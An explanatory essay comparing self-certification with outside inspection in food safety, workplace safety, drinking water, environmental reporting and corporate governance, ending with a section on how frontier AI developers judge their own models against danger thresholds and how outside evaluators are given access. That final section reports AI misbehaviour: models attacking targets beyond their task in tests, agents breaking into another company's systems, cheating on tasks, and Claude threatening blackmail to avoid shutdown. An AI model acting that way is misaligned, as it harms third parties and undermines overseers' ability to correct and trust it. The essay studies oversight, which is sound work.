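Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, fits the claim better. An auditor gave it 96 points out of 100 in July 2011, about a week before the first victims of a listeria outbreak fell ill. The outbreak killed 33 people. The farm had begun washing its melons without disinfectant, in equipment designed for potatoes. The auditor recorded the missing disinfectant but still rated the farm "superior". The owners told congressional investigators that they had replaced their old washing system because the previous year's auditor had criticised it. If so, they took that audit seriously, and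 their attempt to satisfy it created a new danger that the next audit barely penalised.

### Random inspections in California

California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of those it inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that it could have selected but didn't.

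Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no detectable loss of jobs or sales, and no increase in closures. They estimate that each inspection saved about $355,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. These figures are imprecise because they come from about 400 pairs of workplaces, but they give no sign that an inspection makes a firm careless. Firms could have discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries, though that would not easily explain why costs fell by a larger percentage than injuries did.

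### Why inspections and certificates seem to differ

Inquiries into disasters leave out the food plants that were rated "superior" and never poisoned anyone, so they are poor evidence of how certification usually affects care. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied ordinary American workplaces with a private safety certificate called OHSAS 18001. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but their injuries also fell by about a fifth afterwards. Firms choose when to apply, so other improvements may explain part of the fall, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that certificates usually weaken care.

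The California inspections may have worked because employers there seldom know when an inspector is coming, but the evidence that surprise matters is mixed. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied unannounced inspections at American hospitals and found that 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Staff apparently took more care while inspectors were present. But a Danish trial that randomly assigned hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections found no significant difference in how well they met the standards.

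Penalties seem to matter more. Haviland and colleagues (2012) found that injuries at medium-sized Pennsylvania factories fell by 19–24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a fine, but found no such fall after inspections without one. Inspectors fine the factories with the most to fix, so the fines may not explain the whole fall. Still, a fine comes with a list of things to fix, whereas a certificate implies that the firm has finished.

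Legal protection could make a certificate harmful without any change in anyone's attitude. The dam owner in the earlier examples bears $10 million of the cost of a miss and $20 million of the cost of a false alarm, so it lowers the water at a 66.7% chance of failure. If a certificate protected it from most lawsuits and cut its share of a miss to $2 million, its threshold would rise to

20 / (20 + 2) = 90.9%.

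American law gives some manufacturers this kind of protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. An inspection in California gives an employer no comparable protection.

The quality of the examination probably explains more than any of these differences. California's inspectors looked at machines and scaffolding, while the people who signed off the Nimrod looked at documents at most. Government inspectors can make the same mistake. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, describes a butcher whose food safety plan contained false statements and claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed. Public inspectors failed to notice, and his meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector who told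 the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that safety auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

### Robens and the problem of apathy

The California study does not test one version of the claim, that being subject to outside regulation makes every employer less careful. Employers that were not inspected also knew that inspectors existed, so comparing them with inspected employers would not reveal such an effect.

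A British committee led by Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, identified apathy as the main cause of accidents at work in its 1972 report *Safety and Health at Work*. The committee thought the sheer quantity of law encouraged apathy, because people came to see safety as a matter for government inspectors. Robens wanted fewer detailed rules and more responsibility for the people who create risks and work with them. The sociologists Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong replied in 1973 that workers often broke safety rules to keep production going. If they were right, better attitudes would achieve little while managers still rewarded speed.

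Parliament adopted much of his approach in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which gives employers a general duty to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. Accidents at work killed 651 employees that year and 124 workers in 2024–25, though the later figure includes the self-employed. The closure of mines and heavy factories explains part of the fall. Because the Act also kept government inspectors and gave them power to stop dangerous work, the record supports giving firms more responsibility under outside supervision but provides little evidence about leaving them unsupervised.

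Britain later strengthened that supervision where the risks were greatest. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required offshore operators to write safety cases and have a regulator accept them. In principle, writing the case forces an operator to think about its own dangers, as Robens wanted. But the operator may do little of that thinking if it hands the writing to someone else, as happened with the Nimrod.

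### Making someone inside sign first

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He also wanted a stronger outside check. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority. *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable* (Blackburn) quotes the government as saying that the heads of the services would still decide whether an aircraft was safe to enter service. The new authority's role would be to provide assurance.

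The Grenfell inquiry proposed something similar for tall buildings. Before the regulator considered a design, a senior manager at the lead designer would have to state that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to make it safe. A director or senior manager of the main contractor would give a personal undertaking about the construction.

Large American companies already follow this order for their financial controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers assess the controls and top executives sign a statement about them, and an outside auditor then gives its own opinion. Bedard and Graham (2011) found that auditors had detected about three quarters of the weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed. Requiring executives to sign did not ensure that managers found every weakness themselves. Managers may have searched less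 because they knew the auditor was coming, but without the auditor many of the weaknesses would have remained hidden.

A named director could sign an estimate of the chance that the dam will fail, with supporting evidence, before the outside engineer arrives. The engineer would inspect the gauges and the wall and make an estimate without seeing the director's figure, and the licensing office would publish both. If the director estimated 5% and the engineer 25%, the director would have to explain the difference in public. The engineer's approval should give the company no protection in court, because such protection would restore the company's incentive to rely on that approval.

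Personal liability can also bring back the paperwork, because a director who fears prosecution has good reason to buy a thick report from consultants. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices. The permit could limit the director's statement to a few pages and require it to name the technicians who examined the wall and include any doubts they raised.

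## What disclosure achieved where firms judged themselves

Some laws rely on the company's own finding instead of an outside engineer's. Supporters of this arrangement assume that readers can check the finding and that a false one will hurt the company. Several schemes have run long enough to test those assumptions. The most successful covers American tap water, and the least successful lets food companies declare their own ingredients safe without telling the regulator.

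### Utilities that report on their own water

American water utilities test their own water against federal limits for about 90 contaminants and report violations to the state. A 1996 law added a yearly report to customers, which lists the contaminants the utility detected and any violations. The first reports, covering 1998, came out in 1999. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to households, while smaller ones only had to make it available.

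In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference to study 517 utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, comparing the change in violations at those that had to mail the report with the change at those that didn't. Before 1998, the large utilities had broken a rule about once every two years, according to Bennear and Olmstead's summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*. Mailing the report cut their violations by 30–44%, to roughly one every three years, and cut violations of health standards by 40–57%.

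Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the research to 46,900 utilities nationwide from 1990 to 2001. They matched utilities serving more than 500 people, which at least had to publish the report locally, with similar smaller ones that only had to provide it on request. The duty to publish reduced health violations by about a third, and the effect lasted for all four years they studied. Mailing had no consistent additional effect, which is hard to reconcile with the Massachusetts result. The main effect disappeared in one version of the analysis that excluded utilities serving more than 10,000 people, so large utilities may account for much of it.

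It is unclear why the reports worked. A utility has no local competitors, and it would lose little revenue if customers switched to bottled water, because people drink only a tiny fraction of the water it sells. Bennear and Olmstead first suspected that managers feared political complaints. But the national study found no consistent difference between rich and poor counties, or between Democratic and Republican ones, and Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that managers who had to list their violations every year learned to prevent them. Neither explanation depends on customers being able to switch suppliers, which is encouraging for people who live below a dam, because they can't switch either.

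### Fewer violations without cleaner water

A utility can also avoid a violation by taking more samples, even if the water is no cleaner. Under the old federal rule for coliform bacteria, which J. J. Keller (2024) reproduces, a utility that took fewer than 40 samples a month broke the limit if more than one tested positive. A utility that took 40 or more broke it only if more than 5% did. A utility with two positives out of 39 samples was therefore in violation, but one more clean sample would have given it two out of 40, which is exactly 5% and within the limit.

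In *Sampling Out*, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) checked the monthly records of more than 500 Massachusetts utilities from 1993 to 2003 for extra samples taken to avoid violations. The utilities that could most easily escape a violation this way were the most likely to take extra samples. Without those samples, there would have been a significant number of additional violations. Some of the improvement after the mailed reports may therefore have come from extra sampling, but only if the utilities that had to mail them began taking more extra samples after 1998. Baker and colleagues couldn't check this nationally because they would have needed paper records from every utility.

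The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later reduced utilities' incentive to dilute bad results, though residents now learn less as a result. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2013) abolished the monthly violation for repeated coliform detections. The Journalist's Resource reports that since 2016, utilities no longer have to tell residents about coliform found in regular sampling if they find and fix the problem and signs of faecal contamination stay below set levels.

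The lead rule is closer to the dam permit, because the utility itself decides whether a trigger has fired. If the 90th percentile of its samples (the level that nine in ten do not exceed) is above 0.015 milligrams per litre, the utility must take costly corrective steps and warn the public. Below 0.005, it can test less often. *Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding* (Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025) developed a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary rounding. Before 2016, about 3% of medium-sized utilities and 0.5% of small ones reported a figure exactly on a federal threshold, a pattern that chance is unlikely to explain, according to UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*. These clusters almost disappeared after thousands of people in Flint, Michigan, were found to have been exposed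 to dangerous levels of lead. The EPA also issued new guidance against questionable testing at that time, so the study can't show whether the guidance or the public anger made the difference, and it does not allege deliberate fraud.

Pollution readings are more informative than counts of violations. For *Water Works*, Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) collected 266 million readings and found that the share above current health standards halved between 2003 and 2019. So the water got cleaner, although utilities can influence these readings too. The period begins several years after the first customer reports, and federal loans for better equipment explain part of the improvement.

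### Companies that turn themselves in

Since 1995 the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own environmental violations, report them within 21 days and correct them, usually within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Only companies that found the violation through systematic checks qualify for the full reduction. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under it between 1997 and 2003.

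With the penalty for self-reported violations close to zero, Kaplow and Shavell's model implies that almost every violator should come forward. But a company that reports a violation also has to pay to fix it, and may attract scrutiny. Toffel and Short (2008) report in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that one EPA inspector told them he would be more suspicious of a company that had reported itself, since a mistake in one area probably meant mistakes in others. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) add in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that looking for a problem may itself expose it, for example through a disgruntled employee. They suggest that companies mostly report minor violations because they would lose more than they gain by reporting serious ones.

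Companies seem more likely to report their own violations when they fear being caught. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when the EPA had singled out their industry for scrutiny. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (2006) found no such effect when it compared 551 companies that had reported themselves with 551 that had not, but that the authorities had caught breaking the law. Inspectors had probably visited the second group more often than most companies, which would hide the effect of inspections on everyone else.

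Toffel and Short then tested whether self-reporting led to better behaviour by counting accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Among facilities that had reported themselves, those with clean records went on to have fewer releases, but the researchers found no improvement at those with bad records. Regulators sensibly responded by inspecting the clean facilities less often while continuing to watch the others. However, companies chose whether to take part, so the clean ones may have been improving anyway.

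*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a later article by the same researchers, found that facilities were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties. A threatening letter may therefore lead a company to disclose violations without making it much more careful afterwards. The result also suggests a limit to the "inspection holiday" that well-behaved companies receive, because regular inspections may be part of the reason they behave well.

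### Reported and measured pollution

Toffel and Short took their figures on accidental releases from the Toxics Release Inventory, which contains companies' own reports. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release. They don't have to measure their releases, and many estimate them from the materials they use.

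Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Companies had good reason to want lower figures. James Hamilton (1995) found that companies listed in the first published inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it came out. A company could lower its figure by releasing less or by changing its estimate.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the factories' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. For several chemicals, factories reported large falls, but the monitors did not show similar ones. Monitors also pick up pollution from cars and small businesses, so the two series need not match exactly. The second test used Benford's law, which holds that in many large collections of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Monitor readings for lead and nitric acid followed this pattern, but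 the factories' reports did not. Careless estimates or heavy rounding could produce the same mismatch, so it is stronger evidence of bad data than of lying.

Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could reflect factories that fell below the reporting threshold and no longer had to report. Stricter rules can improve the data, though. Tests based on Benford's law suggest that lead reports became more accurate after the EPA tightened its requirements in 2001, even though audits and penalties seem to have become less likely.

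### Comply or explain

Companies listed on the London Stock Exchange's main market have to follow a code of good governance or explain why they haven't. The code recommends, for example, that independent directors make up at least half of a large company's board. Each company decides for itself whether it has complied. Shareholders are supposed to judge the explanations, and can vote against the directors if they aren't convinced.

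Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) read the reports of 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. More companies complied over time. But when companies departed from the code, they gave no explanation in almost one in five cases, and in many others they used a standard phrase that would have fitted any company. The researchers attribute this to shareholders who didn't press for better explanations.

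Good explanations seem to have contained useful information. In separate work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with a genuine reason for departing from the code performed better than those that followed all of it, though successful companies may have felt freer to depart. A shareholder who only counted the provisions each company followed would have rated the companies with genuine reasons below those that complied fully.

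The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, was still dissatisfied with the quality of explanations in 2021. It asked companies to give the background and a convincing reason for any departure, describe the risks and say when they intended to comply. For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, the latest version of the code requires boards to declare whether their most important internal controls were effective and describe any that were not. British companies don't need an outside opinion on those controls. Large American companies do, and their auditors detected most of the unfixed weaknesses, so a British report that describes no weaknesses will deserve some scepticism.

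### Ingredients that companies declare safe

An American food company normally needs the FDA's approval for a new additive, but a 1958 law exempts ingredients that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. Congress had in mind things like salt and vinegar. A company may decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, and can start selling it without telling the FDA or the public. Since the late 1990s the FDA has invited companies to send in their reasoning, but they don't have to.

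Thomas Neltner and colleagues (2013) examined who had judged safety in the 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012.

| Who made the safety judgement | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer chose | 13.3% |
| A panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant | 64.3% |
| A standing panel chosen by a third party | 0% |

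One expert sat on 44% of the panels. A conflict of interest doesn't prove that any of these judgements was wrong, and food companies have their own reasons to keep their products safe. But the judgements covered only ingredients that companies chose to report to the FDA. Neltner and colleagues had earlier estimated that companies had declared about 1,000 other ingredients safe without notifying the agency. The estimate is rough because nobody keeps a list. A company that does notify the FDA can withdraw its notice if the agency raises doubts, and may still sell the ingredient.

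In 2022 hundreds of people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish from the American company Daily Harvest, and 133 went to hospital. The company blamed tara flour, a protein-rich ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA did not announce until May 2024 that tara flour did not qualify as generally recognised as safe. Investigators never proved that it caused the illnesses, but the FDA began assessing it only after people fell ill. An ingredient that slightly raised the risk of heart disease over 20 years would be much harder to trace.

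In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA to explore ending these private declarations. The government's regulatory agenda listed October 2025 as the target for a proposed rule requiring companies to notify the FDA, but the FDA missed that date. Companies can keep deciding in private until a final rule takes effect, and they may argue in court that only Congress can require them to notify the agency. Under the rule, companies would still choose their own experts, but other scientists could at least read what those experts had written.

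### Why some schemes did better

| Scheme | Must the company publish bad news? | Who else can check? |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | Yes | The state, or anyone who tests a tap |
| Audit Policy | No, but reporting it to the EPA reduces the penalty | Inspectors |
| Toxic releases | Yes, above a threshold | Air monitors, for some chemicals |
| Comply or explain | Yes | Shareholders, from what the company tells them |
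| Food ingredients | No | Nobody, unless the company names the ingredient |

Requiring firms to publish bad news doesn't guarantee a good result, since comply-or-explain rules do this and still produce empty explanations. The drinking water reports also had the advantage of using numerical limits, so a utility could not redefine a violation, and of going to a state regulator with the power to act on them. Toffel and Short's findings also suggest that companies police themselves better when an outsider monitors them.

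The consequences of an admission also matter. The yearly water report describes violations that have already happened, so an honest report mainly embarrasses the utility. Under the lead rule, a slightly higher figure could mean expensive corrective work, and some utilities reported figures exactly on the threshold. A dam owner who would lose $20 million of water by admitting that the trigger had fired is much more like those utilities. The dam's permit would at least need to set the dates of the readings and count them all, so that the owner couldn't take extra readings until the average looked better.

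None of these studies compares self-determination with independent determination of the same trigger. The water studies compare utilities that had to publish with utilities that didn't, and both groups tested their own water. That comparison is good evidence that publication improves self-determination, but it can't show that publication makes an outside decider unnecessary.

Food ingredients would be a practical place to compare companies' judgement with an independent panel's. The FDA could draw 100 ingredients at random from those that companies had declared safe, and give the companies' evidence to a panel they had no part in choosing. If the panel rejected two, the companies' judgement would look fairly reliable. If it rejected 30, someone would have to test those ingredients to find out whether the companies had been careless or the panel too cautious. The FDA can't draw such a sample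 at present because it doesn't know which ingredients companies have declared safe.

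## Who decides that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold

Companies that build the most advanced AI models judge their own products, as American food companies do, but the AI companies publish more about how they do it. Many have a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a framework might require the company to protect the model better against theft and misuse before releasing it.

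The developer writes the trigger, runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and has to act if it has. The developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes the assessments as work that internal teams do and outsiders can confirm or supplement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives outside testers much the same role.

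Some companies have internal checks. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the board can delay a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had formally requested a delay twice, without pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger oversight of OpenAI, cites his statement from evidence in a trial involving the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Outsiders don't know when or why the committee requested the delays.

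### Two findings in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber attacks. The 2025 version of its framework reserves this level for models that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the finding, and the company began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and gave everyone else a version that refuses advanced requests.

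The finding is fairly credible because it required OpenAI to restrict a product it wanted to sell, although a frightening rating can help advertise a model as powerful. OpenAI also made the more important judgement, that the safeguards were good enough for a release.

Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports OpenAI's view that the model is dangerous, but a test without the filters doesn't measure how well they work.

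The institute had run into that problem with an earlier model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The company found that the model had reached CB-1, its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with known weapons, but had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel ones. The second finding most needs checking, because wrongly finding that the model is below CB-2 would let the company avoid stronger safeguards.

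Such a decision is also hard to check. In June Anthropic wrote that another model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without its safeguards, but still judged it to be below the CB-2 threshold. A reader can't tell from those words how close the decision was. Publishing the full evidence might help someone build a weapon, which is a good reason for secrecy that doesn't apply to a dam's seepage records.

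### How much the frameworks leave open

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

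The companies kept a lot of discretion over whether a trigger had fired and what would follow. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". It was often unclear who had the final say. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all become more dangerous together without any crossing a threshold.

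Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written frameworks, so a careful company with a vague document would score poorly. Some of the frameworks have since changed. But vagueness matters even at a careful company, because outsiders can't show that it broke a promise if they can't tell what it promised.

Companies can also rewrite the trigger, as European governments did with their deficit rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise and that its current policy defines capability thresholds for the fourth level.

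In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes a critic who complains that the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. A company may have honest reasons for such a change, since nobody knew in 2023 what models would be able to do in 2026. But the company that benefits from the change also decides whether the reasons are good enough.

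### What the law requires

Most of the new laws require a company to publish its reasoning or let someone examine it, but they rarely allow anyone else to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

| Measure | What outsiders do | Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Read what the developer publishes | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Read what the developer publishes and receive incident reports | The developer |
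| Illinois law, from 2028 | Audit the developer | The developer |
| California's SB 813, as first proposed | Certify developers that apply | A private certifier, if the developer applies |
| California's AB 1405 | Register as AI auditors | Not covered |
| EU code of practice | Test the riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer |
| White House accord | Assess safety practices | The developer |

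SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A company that sincerely but wrongly concludes that its model is below a threshold may not have violated anything.

The Illinois audits are a stronger check, but an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure without establishing that the procedure gave the right answer. SB 813, proposed in 2025, came closer to letting outsiders decide whether a threshold had been crossed. It would have let private organisations certify developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, which could have made them less careful. AB 1405 would create a register of auditors, which would at least make them easier to identify.

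Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must let qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe or the company looks for evaluators and can't find any. The company still decides whether the risk is acceptable. But the AI Act, the law behind the code, also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Of these measures, this one most clearly lets an outside body decide, and the Commission can act even if the company hasn't admitted a problem.

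The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The companies choose the evaluator and do not have to accept its findings.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Over 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, protection from retaliation,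 and the same access as senior staff who do similar work. Under these conditions, companies could redact only temporarily and for narrow reasons such as security or privacy.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
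- METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

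None of the four decides whether a model has reached a level in OpenAI's framework. Their work could still reveal that a safeguard behind such a decision doesn't work.

The terms for Apollo, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are the most detailed. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

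The right to report a refusal is valuable unless OpenAI often refuses for good commercial reasons, in which case a refusal would reveal little.

Critics mostly object to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This makes it harder for an employee to report something managers would prefer to keep quiet.

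Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. It also notes that OpenAI admits METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these criticisms rest largely on what OpenAI and the assessors have published.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it is sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. No law required OpenAI to do any of this, and first trials of unfamiliar arrangements are usually limited. But Altman had promised much more two months earlier, which makes the limits harder to defend.

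OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the remaining employees may now hesitate to talk to an assessor, and interviews are most useful when people volunteer information.

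### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to what the open letter asked for. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may say publicly if it thinks one is unjustified.

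The company seems to have moved towards these terms under pressure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

Anthropic gives METR more access than other evaluators. At the first of Anthropic's three levels, an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs permission to publish. At the second, it receives more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. At the third, where METR is, it also gets employee-like access.

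SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is the outside group best placed to judge a finding like the one on CB-2, but it is at the first level, which carries the weakest right to say what it thinks.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares itself to a large bank. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings.

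The legal scholar Evelyn Aswad asks whether the approach will produce meaningful oversight (Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*). One reason for doubt is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators and decides which level each of them gets, so a first-level evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to be agreeable. METR's reviews of parts of the August report are more encouraging. Mowshowitz says METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk is low. Readers learn more from that mixed verdict than from Anthropic's assurance alone.

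### What companies did with outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined what happened after outsiders found problems. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of them as adverse findings that might indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks, and 179 of these met its criteria for a significant risk.

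For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a definite step, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to say explicitly that it was responding to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

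Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the warnings. The 25 recorded responses could be all there were, but if companies publicly credited an evaluator only one time in four, there were 100. A company may fix a security flaw quietly so that attackers don't learn about it. It may also have already known about the problem, or had good reason to think the finding was wrong.

The study does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a warning had any effect. A company that ignores warnings looks the same as one that quietly acts on them, so acting does little for a company's reputation. Requiring a company to answer each significant finding within a fixed time would fix this without changing who makes any decision. The answer could go to a regulator first if publishing it would help attackers.

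### Could an outsider make the decision?

To decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, an outside body would need a measurement it could trust. METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task it completes half the time. The estimate varied widely depending on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as passing a test without doing the task.

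Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It passes 60, but cheats on 20 of those. If the cheated passes count as successes, the success rate is 60%, and the time horizon is longer than eight hours. If they count as failures, the rate is 40%, and the horizon is shorter. Leaving those attempts out gives 40 successes in 80, or exactly 50%. All three methods are defensible, so whether a trigger set at eight hours fires would depend on a choice the framework probably doesn't mention.

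Tests also tend to miss capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with better tools or more patience may get it to do more. Tests can therefore provide strong evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but always weaker evidence that it hasn't.

False alarms are possible too. In 2025 the UK institute criticised many tests of whether models scheme against their users for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a well-known test in which Claude threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had closed off its other options until it did so. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but a poor basis for estimating how often a model would make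 such a threat.

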